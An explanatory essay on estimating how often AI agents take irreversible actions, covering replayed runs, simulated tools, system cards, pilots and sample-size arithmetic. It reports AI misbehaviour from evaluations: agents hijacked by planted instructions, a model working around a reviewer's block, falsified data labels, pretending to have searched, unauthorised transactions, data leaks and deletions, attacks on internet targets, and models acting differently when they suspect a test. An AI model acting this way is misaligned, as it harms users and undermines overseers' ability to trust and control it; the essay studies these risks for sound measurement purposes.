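Code inspection can't cause an accident, and developers can do it early. It can reveal risky choices, such as one application's running code outside the protective container that AutoGen uses by default. But knowing that an agent can run any code barely helps developers estimate the share of its actions that are irreversible, because the code could do anything from renaming a file to wiring money abroad.

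### Replaying recorded runs

Records of earlier runs show how often an agent used each tool. Two benchmark projects had recorded 2,158 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Waghmare and Sufi labelled the 1,209 ordinary runs in this set. The other 949 contained instructions planted to hijack the agent. The researchers counted approval points, the calls at which their rules would make the agent ask for approval before acting.

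| Field, ordinary runs only | Calls | Approval points | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 127 | 6 | 5% |
| Airline | 1,678 | 332 | 20% |
| Retail | 3,591 | 776 | 22% |
| Telephone company | 3,121 | 711 | 23% |
| Office work | 101 | 24 | 24% |
| Banking | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 116 | 47 | 41% |

Not all approval points are irreversible actions. The overall figure of 22% mostly describes the airline, retail and telephone tasks, which supply 96% of the calls, so it would poorly predict the share for an agent that plans trips or posts in Slack. The banking figure is based on 27 calls. Even if those calls were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 48%.

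A replay is good for comparing labelling rules because the agent behaves the same way each time. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the runs where a hijacking succeeded. Their rules would have stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have stopped 18. In the ordinary runs, their rules required only nine more approval points than the simpler rule (1,904 compared with 1,895).

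All 11 additional catches came from Slack tasks, and they depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When the researchers treated such requests as ordinary reading, the number of catches returned to 18. The net increase of nine approval points combines 13 more in Slack with four fewer in office work. A shop could use the same method to check how much its own figure depends on a disputed label.

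But the replay continues as if a clerk had approved every call, even though the agent might have stopped or tried something else after a refusal. The record also covers only the model that produced it, so the shop has to run a newer model to find out what that model would do.

### Simulated tools

Simulated tools let an agent act without real effects. In an early example, ToolEmu, a language model generates the tools' replies (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, 2023). τ²-bench (Barres and colleagues, 2025), the source of the airline, retail and telephone runs above, tests agents that talk to a simulated customer, who can also take actions. This is more realistic, but the result then depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. If the customer gives up easily, for instance, the agent will issue fewer refunds.

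In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make simulated tools more convincing. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, kept the start of each, and had a new model continue it with simulated tools. A judge model then tried to pick out the real continuation. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of online services.

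Read-only access keeps the trial from changing anything outside it. It also means the simulator has to invent the replies to the calls that matter most for the count, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### Destructive actions in system cards

AI companies describe their tests of a new model in documents called system cards, and several from 2026 cover destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions that made mistakes more likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the agent must get the user's approval. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

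| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages count only outcomes the user didn't want, so none of them is an irreversible share. A purchase the user asked for can be just as irreversible as an unauthorised one. If a better model completes more of the purchases people request, its irreversible share could rise while every figure in the table falls. The tests were also designed to cause failures, so they don't show how often failures happen in ordinary work.

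Other system cards have the same limits. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, scores how well the model avoids actions that destroy data. It scored 0.88, up from 0.66 for the original GPT-5-Codex, according to a reproduction of the card's scores by OwnYourAI, a consultancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Both results suggest that newer models are more careful, but they don't help a shop predict how many emails an agent will send.

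A second test in the Astra card is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, using simulated tools. Another model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at the two highest severity levels (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers', so even these figures are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting rates outside the company.

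### A pilot with real customers

In a limited pilot, the shop's agent would handle real complaints with real tools, but software would hold every call labelled irreversible and pass it to a clerk. The log would record what the agent requested and what the clerk did.

Suppose 950 of the agent's 3,600 calls in the pilot are requests to send an email, and the clerk releases 900 and refuses 50. The share is 25% if the shop counts emails sent, which is what the agent did under supervision. If it counts requests, the share is 26.4%, which is closer to what the agent would do unchecked.

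Counting requests can overstate the number of actions, because an agent may ask again after a refusal. OpenAI tested how its models react when an automated reviewer blocks a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar, and Astra never did. If the shop's agent rewrote each refused email and asked again, the 950 requests might represent only 900 emails. The log must therefore link each new attempt to the one before it.

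The shop could avoid refusals by telling the agent that every email had gone out while sending none. This works for the last email in a job, but it fails if the agent asks a supplier for a delivery date, because no reply will come and the agent may never reach the later steps.

A pilot also catches only the calls that the shop has labelled irreversible. An irreversible call with the wrong label goes through, affects a real customer and is missing from the count. The clerk could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the calls that the software didn't hold. A simulated trial would avoid the risk to customers if its sandbox contained the agent, but some agents have affected real systems during tests.

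Waghmare and Sufi recommend live trials of approval rules as a next step for research. The trials would measure whether agents finish their tasks, how often they interrupt people and how much harm they do.

### How many calls a trial needs

Because irreversible calls are rare, a trial needs a large sample. Suppose the true share is p = 0.8% and the bank wants a 95% chance of estimating it to within d = 0.2 percentage points. If the calls are independent, the required number is

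n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 3.84 × 0.008 × 0.992 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 7,600.

Calls from the same run are usually related, so each adds less information than an independent call would. The intra-run correlation ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are no more alike than calls from different runs to 1 if they are always the same. With m calls per run, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

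For 50 calls per run and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the bank needs about 45,000 calls, or 900 runs. The correlation is only an assumption. If it were 0.3, the bank would need about 2,400 runs, and if it were zero, about 150.

Adding runs improves the estimate more than lengthening them. If calls within a run have a correlation of 0.1, a run of 50 calls gives about as much information as 8.5 independent calls, and no run gives more than ten calls' worth, however long. Repeating a task also adds less than trying a new one, because runs of the same task are correlated, as Waghmare and Sufi note of their own recorded runs. A larger sample does not correct labelling errors.

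A different calculation applies when a trial finds no irreversible calls. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 3/n. If a bank's agent deletes nothing in 3,000 independent calls, its true deletion rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At a million calls a month, that would be 1,000 deletions.

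Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found no false data labels in 20,000 of its runs with Astra in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. The upper bound on the rate of falsification is 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%, but only for that situation. Without this explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

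Even a very large trial may contain few serious events. Astra's trial covered more than 54,000 tasks but produced only 34 flags, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.04% and 0.09%.

### When the work changes

A precise figure can still be a bad forecast if people use the agent differently after release. For example, if 0.2% of an agent's calls are irreversible in coding and 6% in customer service, the overall share will be higher than measured if customer service makes up more of the agent's calls after release than it did in testing.

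| Mix of calls | From coding | From customer service | Irreversible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% coding, 10% customer service | 0.18% | 0.60% | 0.78% |
| 60% coding, 40% customer service | 0.12% | 2.40% | 2.52% |

The share more than triples, even though the agent behaves as before in each kind of work. Such a change is plausible because software engineering accounts for almost half of the tool calls Anthropic sampled, and the company expects agents to spread into other industries.

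The mix has to describe calls rather than jobs. Suppose a coding job takes 50 calls and a customer-service job takes five. Then 60 coding jobs produce 3,000 calls, and 40 customer-service jobs produce 200. Customer service makes up 40% of the jobs but only about 6% of the calls, and the irreversible share of all calls is 0.56%.

Customers also choose their own permissions, such as whether the agent may send emails or only draft them. A short pilot will mostly involve inexperienced users, who in Claude Code switch on full automatic approval about half as often as experienced ones. The effect of a permission depends on the model. OpenAI's confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for Sol but by about a third for Astra, which made far fewer without the policy. The bank therefore can't assume that the reduction it measures on one model will hold for the next.

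Tools that the trial agent lacked are harder to allow for. If it could not make payments, for example, its results contain no payment rate to adjust.

### Forecasts that researchers could check

Williams and colleagues tested whether a trial before release can predict how often a model will misbehave afterwards. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the new model's rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, but didn't measure irreversible actions.

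The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts was right in seven.

It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

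The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what people asked for. Without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the bank, since it can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict its customers' requests. But the study compared successive versions of one product and excluded business accounts and the API, so it didn't test what happens when an agent moves into a new kind of work. An error of a factor of 2.5 would also be large for an irreversible share, since a forecast of 0.8% could mean a true share anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

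The share may also change during deployment, so there may be no single figure to predict. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently if it realises it is in a trial. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests. It flagged about 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones that began with a real conversation. Starting a trial from real work therefore removes most of the signs that it is a trial, at least in chat.

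Agents seem more likely to notice that they may be in a test when their tools are simulated. In the internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research found such reasoning in 41% of its Astra samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the measured irreversible share in either direction. An agent that thinks someone is grading it may ask for permission more often than usual, while one that thinks its emails go nowhere may send them more freely. In a simulated cybersecurity test by AISI, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment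 might be fake, and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI is still investigating.

OpenAI repeated its comparison of the two models after removing the tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. This result supports the comparison. However, a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does.

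### Rates that can be reweighted

Anthropic concludes from its study of agents in use that their autonomy "cannot be fully characterized by pre-deployment evaluations alone", because it depends on the user and the product as well as the model. Its best evidence is the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also changing how they used the product. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined. Testing each model before release would not have revealed either change.

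A defender of trials can accept all this and still find them useful, because a trial doesn't have to produce a single figure. It can estimate a separate rate for each kind of task under each permission setting, and the organisation can combine these rates once it knows how people use the agent:

irreversible share = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the irreversible share for combination i in the trial, and wᵢ is the fraction of all calls after release that belong to that combination. The figures below are invented.

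| Task and permission | Rate in the trial | Calls in the first month | Calls a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.2% | 90% | 60% |
| Customer service, agent drafts emails | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| Customer service, agent sends emails | 6% | 2% | 30% |
| Irreversible share of all calls | | 0.38% | 2.02% |

To update the total, the organisation only needs to know the kind of work and the permissions for each call, which it can read from its log without judging again what can be undone. It should still label a small sample of the new calls from time to time. If 3% of the sample were irreversible when the formula gave 2.02%, and the gap was too large to be chance, then either the labelling or the agent's behaviour within some combination of work and permissions would have changed.

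The trial has to sample each combination separately, which makes it larger, but the samples don't need to be the same size. For the earlier mix of 60% coding and 40% customer service, the total is most precise when about 78% of the trial's calls are from customer service. Customer service makes up less of the mix, but its 6% rate adds more uncertainty to the total than coding's 0.2% rate.

This reply works best when the agent keeps the same model and tools. A new model needs new rates, and a new payment tool creates a combination that nobody has tested. The weights also come from deployment, so the defender concedes Anthropic's point that tests before release aren't enough by themselves. On the day of release, the bank has to guess the mix. If the agent's developer publishes the separate rates instead of one total, each customer can at least make that guess for its own work.
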